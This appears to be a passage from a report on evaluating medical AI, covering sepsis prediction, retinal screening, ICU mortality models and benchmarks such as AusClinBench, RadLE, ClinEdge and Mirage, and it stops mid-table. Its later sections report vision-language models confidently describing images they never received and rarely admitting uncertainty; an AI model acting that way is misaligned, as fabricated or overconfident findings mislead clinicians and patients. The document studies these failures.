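Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses decision trees, unlike the first, and each hospital can adjust it to its own past patients before switching it on. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated it over 227,091 visits at four American health systems, all of which had made that adjustment. The old version kept running in the background, so they could compare both on the same patients.

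The new version did better everywhere, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. It also largely passed the kind of test that Kamran and colleagues had introduced, with an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.90 when the team counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. Anyone who cites the 2021 result today should mention the new version's results, although more than 100 organizations were still using the old version in August 2025.

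The differences between sites remain large. The threshold in the table is the score at which the model detects 60% of sepsis cases, and the last two rows give its performance at that threshold.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
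| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

A hospital can't copy another hospital's settings. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, and probably far fewer. MetroHealth, a public hospital in Cleveland, had the best AUROC and specificity of the four, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than in Oregon because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. If sepsis had been as common at MetroHealth as in Oregon, and its specificity had stayed the same, about half of its alerts would have been correct.

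Wong, Currey and colleagues think the model is better at detecting infections that patients already have on arrival than those they develop in hospital. It did worst at the two large referral centres, where patients have more complex conditions and sepsis often starts later.

Two other results make the improvement less impressive. The developer advises against using scores from the first hour if no blood count is available yet, and the team left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in that time. The model gave no reliable warning for these patients, who made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. In the figures above, a visit counts as a success if any score before sepsis passed the threshold. If an alert counted only when sepsis followed within 12 hours, staff would have had to deal with between 21 and 35 alerts to find one case.

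The definition of sepsis is also a problem. The four-site study used a consensus definition called Sepsis-3, which is also the training label for many models. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, researchers gave 153 clinicians vignettes based on eight real cases and asked when they would start antibiotics. On average, the clinicians chose a time 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. A model can therefore predict Sepsis-3 onset several hours ahead and still flag the patient after a doctor would have started antibiotics.

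### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Google's eye-screening system was given photographs that differed from its training data, just as sepsis models are used with different patients and different definitions of sepsis. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, so screening programs look for early damage in photographs of the back of the eye. Thailand has about 1,500 ophthalmologists for roughly 4.5 million people with diabetes, so a program that reads the photographs could save specialists a lot of time.

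The laboratory evidence was strong. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) compared a deep learning program with human graders on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening program. All of the images were "gradable", meaning that someone had already removed those too poor to read. This is a reasonable way to compare a program with human readers, but it doesn't show how often a clinic will produce a photograph that the program can use.

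Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed the system in eleven Thai clinics and interviewed the nurses who used it. Nurses often took the photographs in rooms that were too bright, and the system rejected images below its quality standard, including some in which a person could still have seen something. Slow internet connections delayed uploads. A patient whose photograph was rejected might have to travel to a specialist on another day. An accuracy table would not count these problems as errors, because the system gave no reading that could be wrong.

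Human assessment was also imperfect. Before the system arrived, a nurse assessed each photograph and then sent it to an ophthalmologist. Beede and colleagues found that nurses varied in their ability to assess the photographs, although most felt comfortable judging whether there was any damage at all.

The system read Thai patients' retinal photographs accurately in the clinics. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports on 7,651 patients whom the national program screened between December 2018 and March 2020. The system gave its reading on the spot, and a retina specialist checked every image. Its accuracy for sight-threatening disease was 94.7%. The system referred 31.5% of patients, but that figure includes people with unreadable photographs or poor eyesight as well as those with signs of disease. The problems were in getting a usable photograph and in what happened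 to the patient when there wasn't one.

### Models that tie on the test and differ in use

Sometimes the test can't predict how a model will behave on new equipment because many different models would have earned the same score. Suppose a risk model receives a patient's temperature from two thermometers, one in the mouth and one in the ear, and that the two always agree in the training data. The model could use the first reading, the second, or any mixture:

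temperature used = a × mouth reading + (1 − a) × ear reading

Every value of a gives the same predictions on the training data and the same score on a test set from the same hospital. Suppose the model is then used at a hospital where the ear thermometers read two degrees low. It will miss most fevers if a = 0, but its predictions won't change if a = 1. Nothing in training favors either value, so the one the model learns depends on something arbitrary, such as the random numbers used to start training.

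This is underspecification, where many models score equally on the test but behave differently in use. The training loss does not favour any of these models over the others, unlike in shortcut learning, where relying on a cue lowers the loss and training therefore favours it.

The term "underspecification" comes from D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained several copies of the same model that differed only in their random starting point, then compared the copies on inputs chosen to stress them. Copies of an eye-screening model performed almost equally on the ordinary test but differed more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. Copies of a skin-condition model varied in how well they did on particular skin types. A third model predicted kidney injury from patient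 records, and its copies reacted differently when the researchers changed the time of day and the selection of laboratory tests in the record.

The copy with the highest test score is therefore hardly more likely than the others to work best with the new camera. More test images from the same hospital don't help the developer choose, because the copies agree on those. To tell the copies apart, the developer has to test them on inputs that differ from those images in a way that matters for use.

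### Patients made critically ill on paper

Very sick patients can also be rare in the training data. In *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025) tested models that use the first 48 hours of data to predict whether an intensive care patient will die in hospital. The models are standard research designs, not products in hospital use. The team trained some on MIMIC-III, a public collection with 21,139 suitable records, 13.2% of which were for patients who died.

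To make test cases, they took the records of five patients who had survived with healthy readings, moved one or more vital signs into a dangerous range for the whole 48 hours, and left everything else unchanged. A model that responds to dangerous vital signs should predict a high risk of death for these altered records. The table shows how often three of the models did.

| Model | One vital sign critical | Several vital signs critical |
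|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum of the inputs) | 37.7% | 6.2% |
| LSTM (a neural network that processes the hours in order) | 37.8% | 45.7% |
| Channel-wise LSTM (the same, but handling each vital sign separately first) | 22.4% | 69.3% |

These percentages probably exaggerate the problem. Two doctors reviewed 18 of the 177,507 cases, and the team labelled the rest as deaths because medical references list their readings as dangerous. But a patient with one abnormal reading and otherwise perfect health may well survive, so a low predicted risk isn't always a mistake. Some of the artificial patients may also be impossible, since a person can hardly breathe at a dangerously low rate for two days while every other measurement stays normal.

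The models also ranked some patients' risks in the wrong order. Pias and colleagues varied the Glasgow Coma Scale, which scores a patient's eye opening, speech and movement, with lower scores meaning deeper unconsciousness. The channel-wise network predicted a 1% risk of death for a patient with normal eye opening and speech but the lowest movement score. When the movement score improved by two points, the predicted risk rose to 58%. This order is wrong whatever the true risks are, because a patient who moves less should not be rated safer. Logistic regression made a similar mistake, lowering the predicted risk in every case when six vital signs became critically high together.

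The AAMC's list of warning signs shows that clinicians expect a new doctor to recognise such readings as an emergency. However, no students took this test, and estimating a probability of death would be harder for them than deciding whether to call for help.

Pias and colleagues found that most readings in the training data cluster around the middle, with too few at the dangerous ends, and this is the obvious explanation for the failures. They also measured how far the artificial cases lay from the training data, using the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the average amount by which the values in one set would have to move to match the other. The distance was 12.4 for the ordinary test set and 33.4 for the cases with several critical signs. For a model of breast cancer survival, the distance for the artificial cases was only 9.8, and that model got about 90% or more of them right.

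That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the ordinary breast cancer test set was 2.1 away. The artificial breast cancer cases were therefore almost five times as far out as the ordinary ones, while the artificial intensive care cases were less than three times as far out. Distance also doesn't explain why both neural networks did better when several vital signs were critical than when only one was. Pias and colleagues suggest that several abnormal readings give a network more clues.

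The team tried to fix the imbalance by generating artificial cases of patients who died or by giving the real ones more weight in training, but the models remained largely unresponsive. Thin data could still be the cause, because both methods increase the share of deaths rather than the share of extreme readings. A common way to generate cases is to interpolate between existing ones, which can't fill a range that contains no patients. The patients who died in the training data had vital signs fairly similar to the survivors', so more cases like theirs would add little information about extremes.

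Some failures come from the model's design. Both a very slow and a very fast breathing rate are dangerous, so the risk should follow a U-shaped curve. The logistic regression responded to at most one end of the range for each vital sign. The LSTM can represent a U-shape but produced one only for systolic blood pressure. A transformer, a newer kind of network, also produced one only for systolic blood pressure, though it was otherwise more responsive.

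Treatment may also contribute, as it did with asthma. Intensive care staff act on a dangerous reading within minutes, so the records contain many patients who had such a reading and survived. Pias and colleagues did not test this. They conclude that models trained only on patient data lack basic medical knowledge, such as the normal range of a vital sign, and that developers will have to supply it in some other way.

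### When the rules change

Language models' training data covers normal ranges many times over. The models more often go wrong because the right answer depends on the country and the year. Doctors in Melbourne and Boston may have to prescribe differently for identical patients, and either may have to change what they prescribe when a guideline changes. This is a shift in P(Y|X), and training on more patient data from before the change only reinforces the old answer.

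*AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) measured this for Australia. Epstein, a general practitioner at Monash University, wrote 142 short vignettes about medicine subsidies, billing, doctors' legal obligations, vaccination and screening, and the warning signs that call for urgent care. Between July and October 2026, he gave them to 28 language models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Each model answered every question twice, once from the question alone and once with the relevant clause of the rule attached.

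Without the rule, scores ranged from 51.5% for Llama 4 Maverick to 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra Pro. A pair of answers failed if either was wrong. In 684 of the 791 failed pairs (86%), the model was wrong without the rule and right with it. In 81 it was wrong both times, and in 26 it was right without the rule and wrong with it. The last two groups are small enough to be partly noise, since a model run twice under identical conditions gave different results on 2.8% of the questions.

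Even on questions where the clause gave away no value from the answer key, 81% of failures disappeared. The share was 92% on the 37 questions where the clause contained a value from the answer key that was missing from the question.

Many of the wrong answers followed outdated Australian rules or rules from other countries. All 28 models wrongly answered a question about a recently changed vaccine recommendation for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander adults, and 25 of them gave the previous Australian rule. With the clause, all 28 answered correctly. On a question about ear infections in Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander children, eight models gave the antibiotic dose from another country's guidance. Epstein also tried to classify 571 wrong answers from the July run, but could do so for only 153. Of those, 66% were outdated Australian rules, 22% were foreign rules and 12% matched no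 rule.

The answer key was also out of date for one question, about preventing a recurrence of rheumatic fever. Epstein had taken the answer from a 2017 review, but the guideline changed in 2020. At first, 19 models lost the point for giving the current rule. He has since corrected the key, but he wrote all of the keys himself and nobody has independently reviewed them.

It's unclear how many of these questions are novice-level tasks. No clinicians took the test, and Epstein notes that prescribing software supplies most of the details on subsidies, the area with the lowest average score (56%). A junior doctor would look up the rule. The models averaged 79% on the warning signs for urgent care, which are much closer to what a beginner should know, though that area had only 20 questions.

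Most models differed more clearly from a careful beginner in how rarely they indicated that they could not answer, although the form allowed them to decline. The share of questions with a wrong answer and no such indication ranged from 6.6% to 47.8%. On five vaccination questions where the guideline makes no recommendation, 82% of the answers gave one.

All ten models that Epstein tested in July also improved when they could search the web, scoring between 84% and 95%, even though he had written some questions so that the easiest answer to find online was outdated or foreign. When he supplied the clause himself, it was always the right one, so a product that retrieves the wrong clause could do worse. Even with the right clause, some models answered wrongly. One rule applied "unless there are exceptional circumstances", but 13 of the 28 models given that sentence answered that there were no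 exceptions.

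## Findings that general-purpose models miss or misplace in medical images

In AusClinBench, the models usually lacked a rule, and attaching the right clause corrected most of their answers. A medical image usually contains everything needed for the answer, but vision-language models have often missed findings that a doctor notices at a glance.

### Orientation, contrast dye and wisdom teeth

*MedBLINK* (Bigverdi, Ikezogwo and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of eight simple tasks that can be done at a glance, chosen with the help of a senior radiologist. It has 1,429 multiple-choice questions about 1,605 images. One task is to decide whether an X-ray is upside down. Another is to decide whether a CT scan, which shows the body in cross-sectional slices, was taken with contrast dye, a fluid that makes blood vessels and organs stand out.

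The team tested 19 models. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 65%, compared with 96.4% for experts and about 43% for guessing. The table gives the scores of the three commercial models, in percent.

| Task | Guessing | Experts | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast dye in a CT scan | 50 | 97.5 | 50.0 | 57.1 | 50.3 |
| Chest X-ray upside down | 50 | 100 | 82.4 | 93.3 | 80.1 |
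| Pelvic X-ray upside down | 50 | 100 | 100 | 79.5 | 67.6 |
| Child's or adult's chest | 50 | 93.6 | 89.0 | 94.7 | 86.7 |
| CT slice closer to the pelvis | 50 | 100 | 61.0 | 21.5 | 43.7 |
| Dot nearest the surface in a skin sample | 33 | 99.2 | 52.2 | 64.0 | 44.3 |
| Dot nearest the skin in an ultrasound | 33 | 100 | 38.2 | 60.6 | 42.9 |
| Deepest dot in an endoscopy picture | 33 | 95.1 | 73.5 | 76.5 | 67.4 |
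| Number of wisdom teeth | 33 | 81.8 | 38.6 | 35.6 | 12.9 |

Of the 16 models tested on the contrast task, 13 scored exactly 50.0%. Half of the scans had contrast, so a model would get this score by giving the same answer every time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was one of the 13, but it scored 84.1% when the prompt included a few solved examples. Apparently, it could distinguish the two kinds of scan but hadn't connected the difference with the words "contrast-enhanced". LLaVA-OneVision, an open model, stayed at 50% even with solved examples.

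On the CT slice task, one version of the open model InternVL 2.5 picked the right slice only 10.8% of the time. The supplement to *MedBLINK* (2025) lists slice 1 as the correct answer to 127 of the 176 questions, so a model that always answered "1" would score 72.2%, and one that always answered "2" would score 27.8%. Since 10.8% is below both, InternVL probably told the slices apart but chose the wrong one, unless many of its answers were unusable. Med-Flamingo, a medical model, had the highest score on this task, 72.1%, but it may simply have answered "1" nearly every time.

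A small image classifier trained only to check orientation got every chest and pelvic X-ray right, so the images do contain the information needed for the task. The four medical vision-language models averaged between 44% and 47% accuracy, hardly better than guessing.

The human baseline comes from four experts, three of them co-authors of the paper, and some tasks may have had only one expert. No students took part, so the claim that any student could see that an X-ray is upside down, though probably true, rests at best on clinicians' judgement. The tasks also aren't all trivial, since the experts got nearly a fifth of the wisdom tooth questions wrong.

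All three commercial models in the table date from 2024, so their scores are out of date. *The Cost of Language* (2026) used MedBLINK to test seven general models and two versions of MedGemma, Google's open medical model, after erasing part of each model's internal representation of either the text or the image. The general models lost 9.7 points of accuracy when the erasure affected the text and 5.0 when it affected the image. For MedGemma, the losses were 8.0 and 3.1. The answers seem to have depended more on the text than on the image, although some loss from damaging the text was inevitable, because a model has to understand the question to answer it.

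### Left, right, above and below

Wolf, Hillenhagen and colleagues (2025), in *Your other Left!*, found a clearer case of models relying on words over the image. They randomly flipped and rotated 4,878 slices from abdominal CT scans and asked questions such as "Is the left kidney below the stomach?" GPT-4o and three open models all scored around 50%, no better than guessing, since the right answer was yes half the time.

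The researchers then marked the two organs in each picture with letters, numbers or coloured dots and mentioned the marks in the question, as in "Is the left kidney (A) below the stomach (B)?" The marks helped only slightly. But when the researchers removed the organ names and asked whether A was below B, GPT-4o scored over 85%, and Pixtral, an open model, scored over 75% with dots. Both questions concern the same two points, and the first only adds the organ names, so the names must have led GPT-4o to the wrong answer.

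The likely reason is that the model answered from its knowledge of where organs usually are. Wolf and colleagues checked this by rescoring the answers to the left-right questions against normal anatomy instead of the picture. GPT-4o's score rose from 50.6% to 75.7% and Pixtral's from 50.8% to 57.4%. The other two models stayed close to chance under both scoring methods. They also did poorly with marks on a plain white background, so their trouble with position isn't specific to medicine.

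A radiologist might also have given the anatomical answer to the left-right questions, because radiologists normally mean the patient's right and not the viewer's. However, the prompt told the models to answer from the image and not from anatomy. The questions about above and below don't have this ambiguity, and GPT-4o can't have done much better on them, since it scored about 50% both on the left-right questions and overall.

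Wolf and colleagues report no human baseline for the task, which they call fundamental. A beginner who could identify both organs could easily say which was higher in the image. But the software that labelled the scans recognises 117 structures, including individual muscles and blood vessels, and a beginner wouldn't know all of them on a rotated slice.

A model that relies on normal anatomy will be right about most patients but wrong about those whose organs are mirrored or whose tumour has pushed an organ aside, for whom position matters a great deal.

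Researchers in Hyderabad compared the heat maps of four vision-language models with the regions that radiologists had marked on chest X-rays, according to The New Indian Express' *What AI sees in an X-ray may not be what doctors see*. *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* (2026), a Russian report on the study, says that in typical cases the models' maps located the disease no better than a fixed template of where that disease usually occurs. Two of the models, MAIRA-2 and MedGemma, showed that they were using the particular image, but only in atypical cases.

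### Radiology's Last Exam

These tests use easy questions, but for *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) asked radiologists and residents at several institutions for difficult cases. Two radiologists chose 50 of them: 24 CT scans, 13 MRI scans and 13 X-rays, each with a single diagnosis that a reader could reach from the image alone. Readers had to name the most specific diagnosis. An exact match earned one point and a partly correct answer half a point.

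Four board-certified radiologists averaged 83%, and four radiology trainees averaged 45%. GPT-5 scored 30%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 29%, OpenAI's o3 23% and Grok-4 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1 scored 1%.

RadLE uses expert-level cases. Radiology trainees, who are already doctors, failed on more than half of the exam. Students and first-year doctors couldn't be expected to solve the cases that trainees missed, so RadLE measures the gap between models and specialists rather than novice-level skill.

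The trainees' published score of 45% also needs some caution, because it doesn't match the paper's results by type of scan. Trainees scored 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-rays, which averages to 56% when weighted by the number of cases. The same calculation for GPT-5 gives its published score of 30%. The paper does not explain the mismatch in the trainees' score.

Two months later, the team gave the same cases to Google's next model and published the results as *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025). Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 51% in one run through the web interface and averaged 57% over three runs through the programming interface. Both scores are higher than the trainees' if the trainees scored 45%. If they scored 56%, the first is lower and the second about equal. Both scores are more than 20 points above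 the best model's score in the first test.

More reasoning effort barely changed GPT-5's score. Datta and colleagues ran the model at three levels of effort, and it scored 25%, 25% and 26%, although the highest level took about 66 seconds per case and the lowest about 10.

Acute appendicitis was one of the cases that Gemini 3.0 Pro solved and GPT-5 did not. GPT-5 considered two kinds of intussusception (one part of the bowel sliding into another) and Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the gut, then answered intussusception. Gemini identified the swollen appendix and ruled out several similar conditions. Medical students learn to suspect appendicitis from the patient's pain and tenderness, but neither model was given that information.

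### How GPT-5 went wrong

The team also read the models' reasoning text and sorted the mistakes into perceptual, interpretive and communication errors. The examples below all come from GPT-5.

| Error | Group | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Under-detection | Perceptual | Missed a ureter that bulged into the bladder |
| Over-detection | Perceptual | Reported cysts in normal kidneys in that same image and diagnosed polycystic kidney disease |
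| Mislocalization | Perceptual | Saw a cyst in the middle of the chest but did not place it inside the heart |
| Misinterpretation | Interpretive | Saw a raised collarbone but diagnosed a dislocated shoulder joint |
| Premature closure | Interpretive | Looked at one part of the brainstem and settled on the wrong brain disease |
| Findings-summary discordance | Communication | Described overinflated lungs, then called the X-ray normal |

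The team also described four biases that can contribute to any of these errors. One is availability bias, a preference for familiar diagnoses. GPT-5 tended to diagnose rare chest conditions as pneumonia or a blood clot in the lung, presumably because those are common in public datasets. The other three are sticking to a first guess, neglecting part of the image, and being swayed by the prompt's framing.

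The taxonomy helps describe mistakes but gives little indication of how often they occur, because the team published no counts. The reasoning text may also not accurately reflect how the model reached its answer, and Datta and colleagues call the biases observed tendencies, not established mechanisms. At least one example looks more like a fault of the test than of the model. GPT-5 recognised two abnormal joins between the bones of a foot but named only one in its answer, and the prompt had demanded a single diagnosis with no further text.

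### Points for confidence

The first version gave models no credit for expressing uncertainty. The second, from July 2026, has 200 cases and lets the model answer "I don't know" or rate its confidence from 0 to 4. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, a high-confidence correct answer earns full points, a high-confidence wrong answer loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero.

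The maximum is 2,000 points, or 10 per case if all cases count equally. Suppose two readers each get 140 cases right with full confidence. The first gets the other 60 wrong, also with full confidence, and finishes with 1,400 − 600 = 800 points. The second says "I don't know" to 40 of those 60 and finishes with 1,400 − 200 = 1,200. Both are 70% accurate, but the second would mislead a doctor much less often.

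A panel of radiologists scored 988.7, and the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. The gap in raw accuracy was much smaller, and Gemini 3 Pro, which made the most correct diagnoses of any model, came close to the radiologists. Much of the gap in scores therefore came from confident mistakes, especially by open models and models trained for medicine, which tried to answer nearly every case. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was the best at recognising cases it should hand over to a person.

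The scoring may reward readers for knowing when not to answer, but not for giving an honest middle confidence rating. If a right answer at each confidence level gains v points and a wrong one loses v, a reader with probability p of being right has an expected score of v × p − v × (1 − p), or v(2p − 1). When p is above one half, this is positive and largest at the highest v, so a reader who is 60% sure does best by claiming full confidence. The lab has announced a full paper, which should clarify how the middle levels are scored.

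### ClinEdge and the second fracture

Doctors reading an X-ray learn to keep looking after they find something, because a patient with one broken bone may have another. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, claim that current models don't do this. In October 2026 they published results for seven systems, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Fable 5, on 32 real cases, mostly in orthopaedics. An orthopaedic surgeon graded all 224 answers against what had happened to the patient, and a panel of 19 physicians reviewed the grades. Of the 224 answers, 47 (21%) passed. Each system passed between 5 and 8 of the 32 cases, which is too close to rank them.

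In one of the four published cases, a 25-year-old man has been in a road accident and his X-ray shows fractures of the thigh bone and kneecap. Two of the seven systems found both fractures. One found the thigh fracture but missed the kneecap, three made no correct diagnosis, and the image failed to upload to the seventh. In an unpublished case, all seven missed a hidden second fracture of the hip.

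In the published example, only one system clearly found the first fracture and missed the second. The other evidence comes from the surgeon's notes on cases that outsiders can't see. The second fracture may also be harder to spot, so that a model would miss it even if it were the only one. Testing the systems on the same kind of fracture with and without another injury in the image would show whether the other injury causes the miss. Sharma and colleagues propose measuring the share of expert-identified findings in an image that a system reports, which would help, but they haven't published any values.

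The 21% figure can't be applied to ordinary patients, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. Cases were included only if they had a feature that the doctors expected to defeat pattern matching, such as a hidden finding or a misleading history. Six of the patients appear twice, once with answer options and once without. Some of the wrong options are answers the systems had given in free text, so it isn't surprising that most of the systems chose the same wrong option on 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases.

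The paper treats such shared mistakes as a sign of shared training data. Its statistical evidence is that pairs of systems agreed on 74.4% of pass-or-fail verdicts, compared with the 66.8% expected if they failed independently. But the 66.8% figure assumes that every case is equally hard. If a few cases were easier and many were very hard, agreement would be higher, even among human readers who had nothing in common but the cases.

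Sharma and colleagues have no human baseline, though they plan to add physicians in the next version. Their statement that a surgical trainee is expected to handle this material rests on clinicians' judgement. They also have a financial interest in the result, since they keep 28 cases private and may sell evaluations on them to AI developers. That doesn't make the grades wrong, and anyone can replay the saved conversations for the published cases. But the surgeon who led the grading also picked the cases and wrote the questions, so an independent group should repeat the work before anyone relies on the percentage.

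When a system failed a case, it never expressed doubt, asked for a better image or declined to answer. This observation depends less on the choice of cases. The second version of RadLE found similar behavior in many models, although it came from a different team, used different cases and explicitly allowed models to say "I don't know".

### A specialised model and the British radiology exam

The Australian company Harrison.ai believes that general models fail because they lack training on radiology. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that the company trained on about 6.5 million imaging studies. It was the only system in the comparison to pass a simulation of part of the examination for Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists (FRCR), which trainee radiologists in the United Kingdom take. The company says that its previous model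 scored 85.67% on an earlier simulation and that every other model scored below 50%.

The company made this claim about a test it set up itself. It estimated the pass marks with the Angoff method, in which judges estimate how likely a barely competent candidate is to get each question right. It then checked the marks in-house, and a language model graded the answers. None of this is improper, but it means that people who wanted the model to pass made several of the choices in the test.

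Outside evaluations are favourable, though less dramatic. Mall and colleagues cite one by Mass General Brigham and the American College of Radiology, in which evaluators found 65.4% of the previous model's draft reports clinically acceptable, compared with 79.6% of radiologists' reports. They also cite a study in which that model reported findings that weren't there in 5.7% of cases, while Gemini 2.5 did so in 10.8%. Neither of the company's models is approved for clinical use.

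Medical training alone doesn't explain the difference. The medical models in MedBLINK did worse than the best general ones, and those in the second version of RadLE were often wrong with high confidence. Harrison.ai's model may do better because it was trained on far more radiology data, but the company hasn't published enough about its design for outsiders to check.

General models can do well on a radiology exam. Morton's *LLMs perform well on Japanese radiology board exam* reports on a University of Tokyo study of eight models, in which o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did best and had improved substantially on earlier models. The same two models scored 23% and 29% on the first version of RadLE. The Japanese exam is presumably easier. It also has written questions, while a RadLE case is only a picture with a standard instruction, so some of the models' success in Japan may have come from the text.

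## Correct answers to image questions without use of the image

The simplest way to find out how much of a score comes from the text is to ask the same questions without the image. This input-removal test checks whether the score falls to chance when the model lacks information it needs to answer. If a question about a chest X-ray has four options and depends on the X-ray, a model without it should be right about 25% of the time. Ideally, the model would report that the X-ray is missing.

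### Descriptions of images that nobody sent

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models often describe images they were never given. The Stanford-led team put together 200 questions about pictures in 20 categories, including X-rays, skin lesions, birds and circuit diagrams, and sent them to the models without the pictures. They counted an answer as a mirage if it described the picture with no sign of doubt and no mention that it was missing, and they used GPT-5 to sort the answers. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average.

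Many of the answers were detailed. GPT-5 wrote a structured report on a chest X-ray that did not exist and concluded that the X-ray was normal. When asked which tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, and each listed structures that would be visible in the tissue it named.

To find out which diagnoses a model gives when the image is missing, the team asked Gemini 3 Pro for a final diagnosis 200 times for each of five image types: skin photographs, heart tracings, brain scans, chest X-rays and tissue slides. "Normal" and replies with no diagnosis were among the most common answers, but diseases together clearly outnumbered them. Heart attacks and melanoma, which need prompt treatment, came up often.

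That experiment tested only one model, and its prompt falsely stated that the message had one attachment. This line imitated what software adds when a user sends a picture, so the experiment resembles an upload that fails without anyone noticing. The bias towards disease may not hold for every model or prompt. Invented findings can also be falsely reassuring, as with GPT-5's "normal" X-ray.

How often the models produced mirages depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. When the team added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models produced them 90% to 100% of the time. In ordinary chat programs, the models noticed a missing picture more often, but not when the message mentioned an attachment.

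### How much of the score remains

Asadi and colleagues also ran six widely used benchmarks without their images or videos, three of them medical. They summarised the results in a mirage score:

mirage score = (accuracy without images / accuracy with images) × 100%

GPT-5.1 correctly answered 43.8% of the questions in MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, without the images and 61.5% with them, which gives a mirage score of 71%. Across six benchmarks, four models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average without the images, and the medical benchmarks were at the upper end of that range.

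These percentages exaggerate the problem, because the formula doesn't subtract lucky guesses. The team used a version of the radiology benchmark VQA-RAD that has only yes-or-no questions. A model that is right 75% of the time with the images and guesses at random without them would get a mirage score of 67%, even if the questions contained no clues. MicroVQA questions have five options, so guessing would score 20%. GPT-5.1 scored 41.5 points above that with the images and 23.8 points above it without them. It therefore kept more than half of its lead over guessing without the images, which is still a serious flaw in a test of image reading.

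The table gives the accuracy of three models in percent, first without and then with images. MedXpertQA-MM has expert-level medical questions, and MMMU-Pro covers 30 academic subjects.

| Benchmark | Guessing | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 20 | 43.8 / 61.5 | 44.9 / 63.5 | 32.1 / 68.8 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 20 | 43.9 / 65.5 | 49.2 / 65.9 | 37.9 / 77.8 |
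| MMMU-Pro | 25 | 47.9 / 76.0 | 49.6 / 68.0 | 44.6 / 81.0 |

Two of these results contradict one of the paper's main claims, that every model scored more points without images than it gained from having them. Gemini 3 Pro gained 36.7 points from the images on MicroVQA, more than the 32.1 it scored without them, and the same is true on MedXpertQA-MM. The figures without images come from counts that the team reported for a later step, so the team may have run the models twice and got different results. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

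The prompts for these three benchmarks also required the models to select an answer. The scores therefore show how many questions a model can answer without the image, but not whether it would have detected that the image was missing.

Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?*, ran a similar experiment in Italian. They chose 60 questions from the state exam for doctors that explicitly asked candidates to interpret an image, then replaced every image with the same blank one. Each model answered the full set ten times. With five options per question, guessing would score 20%.

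| Model | Real image | Blank image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.0% | 79.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 83.7% | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 55.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.8% | 77.2% |

Felizzi and colleagues interpret GPT-4o's large drop in accuracy as a sign that it depends most on the images. But they note that the drop came largely from refusals, which counted as errors. When an endoscopy picture of the bowel was missing, for instance, GPT-4o replied that it couldn't deduce anything from the image and gave no diagnosis, as a careful student would. A large drop in accuracy alone therefore doesn't show whether a model uses the images or merely declines to answer without them.

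With only 60 questions, the smaller drops in score could be partly due to chance. GPT-5-mini's margin of error, for example, ran from 81.3% to 94.7% with the real images and from 69.7% to 89.3% with blank ones, so the two ranges overlap. It is still remarkable that three models scored over 75% with blank images on questions that people had picked because they seemed to need the image.

Some of these correct answers come from ordinary clinical reasoning. One question described a 73-year-old man with a growing, brown, rough, clearly outlined lesion and several similar ones on his trunk. That description alone suggests a seborrheic keratosis, a harmless skin growth. GPT-4o chose that answer without the photographs, and a doctor might have too. Giving doctors the same questions without images would show how much of a model's score comes from legitimate use of the patient's history and how much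 from quirks of the test.

### Clues in the options and the question set

Felizzi and colleagues based their method on stress tests from Microsoft Research, which varied the questions in more ways. Those tests included image questions from two medical journals, JAMA and the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). Removing the images lowered GPT-5's score from 86.6% to 82.9% on the JAMA questions and from 80.9% to 67.6% on the NEJM questions. Clinicians who rated both sets judged the JAMA questions mostly solvable from the text.

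The researchers then hand-picked 175 NEJM questions that they judged to require the image. They first removed the images, then also shuffled the five answer options. In another variant, they kept the correct option and replaced all four wrong ones. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | With image | No image | No image, options shuffled | No image, wrong options replaced | With image, wrong options replaced |
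|---|---|---|---|---|---|
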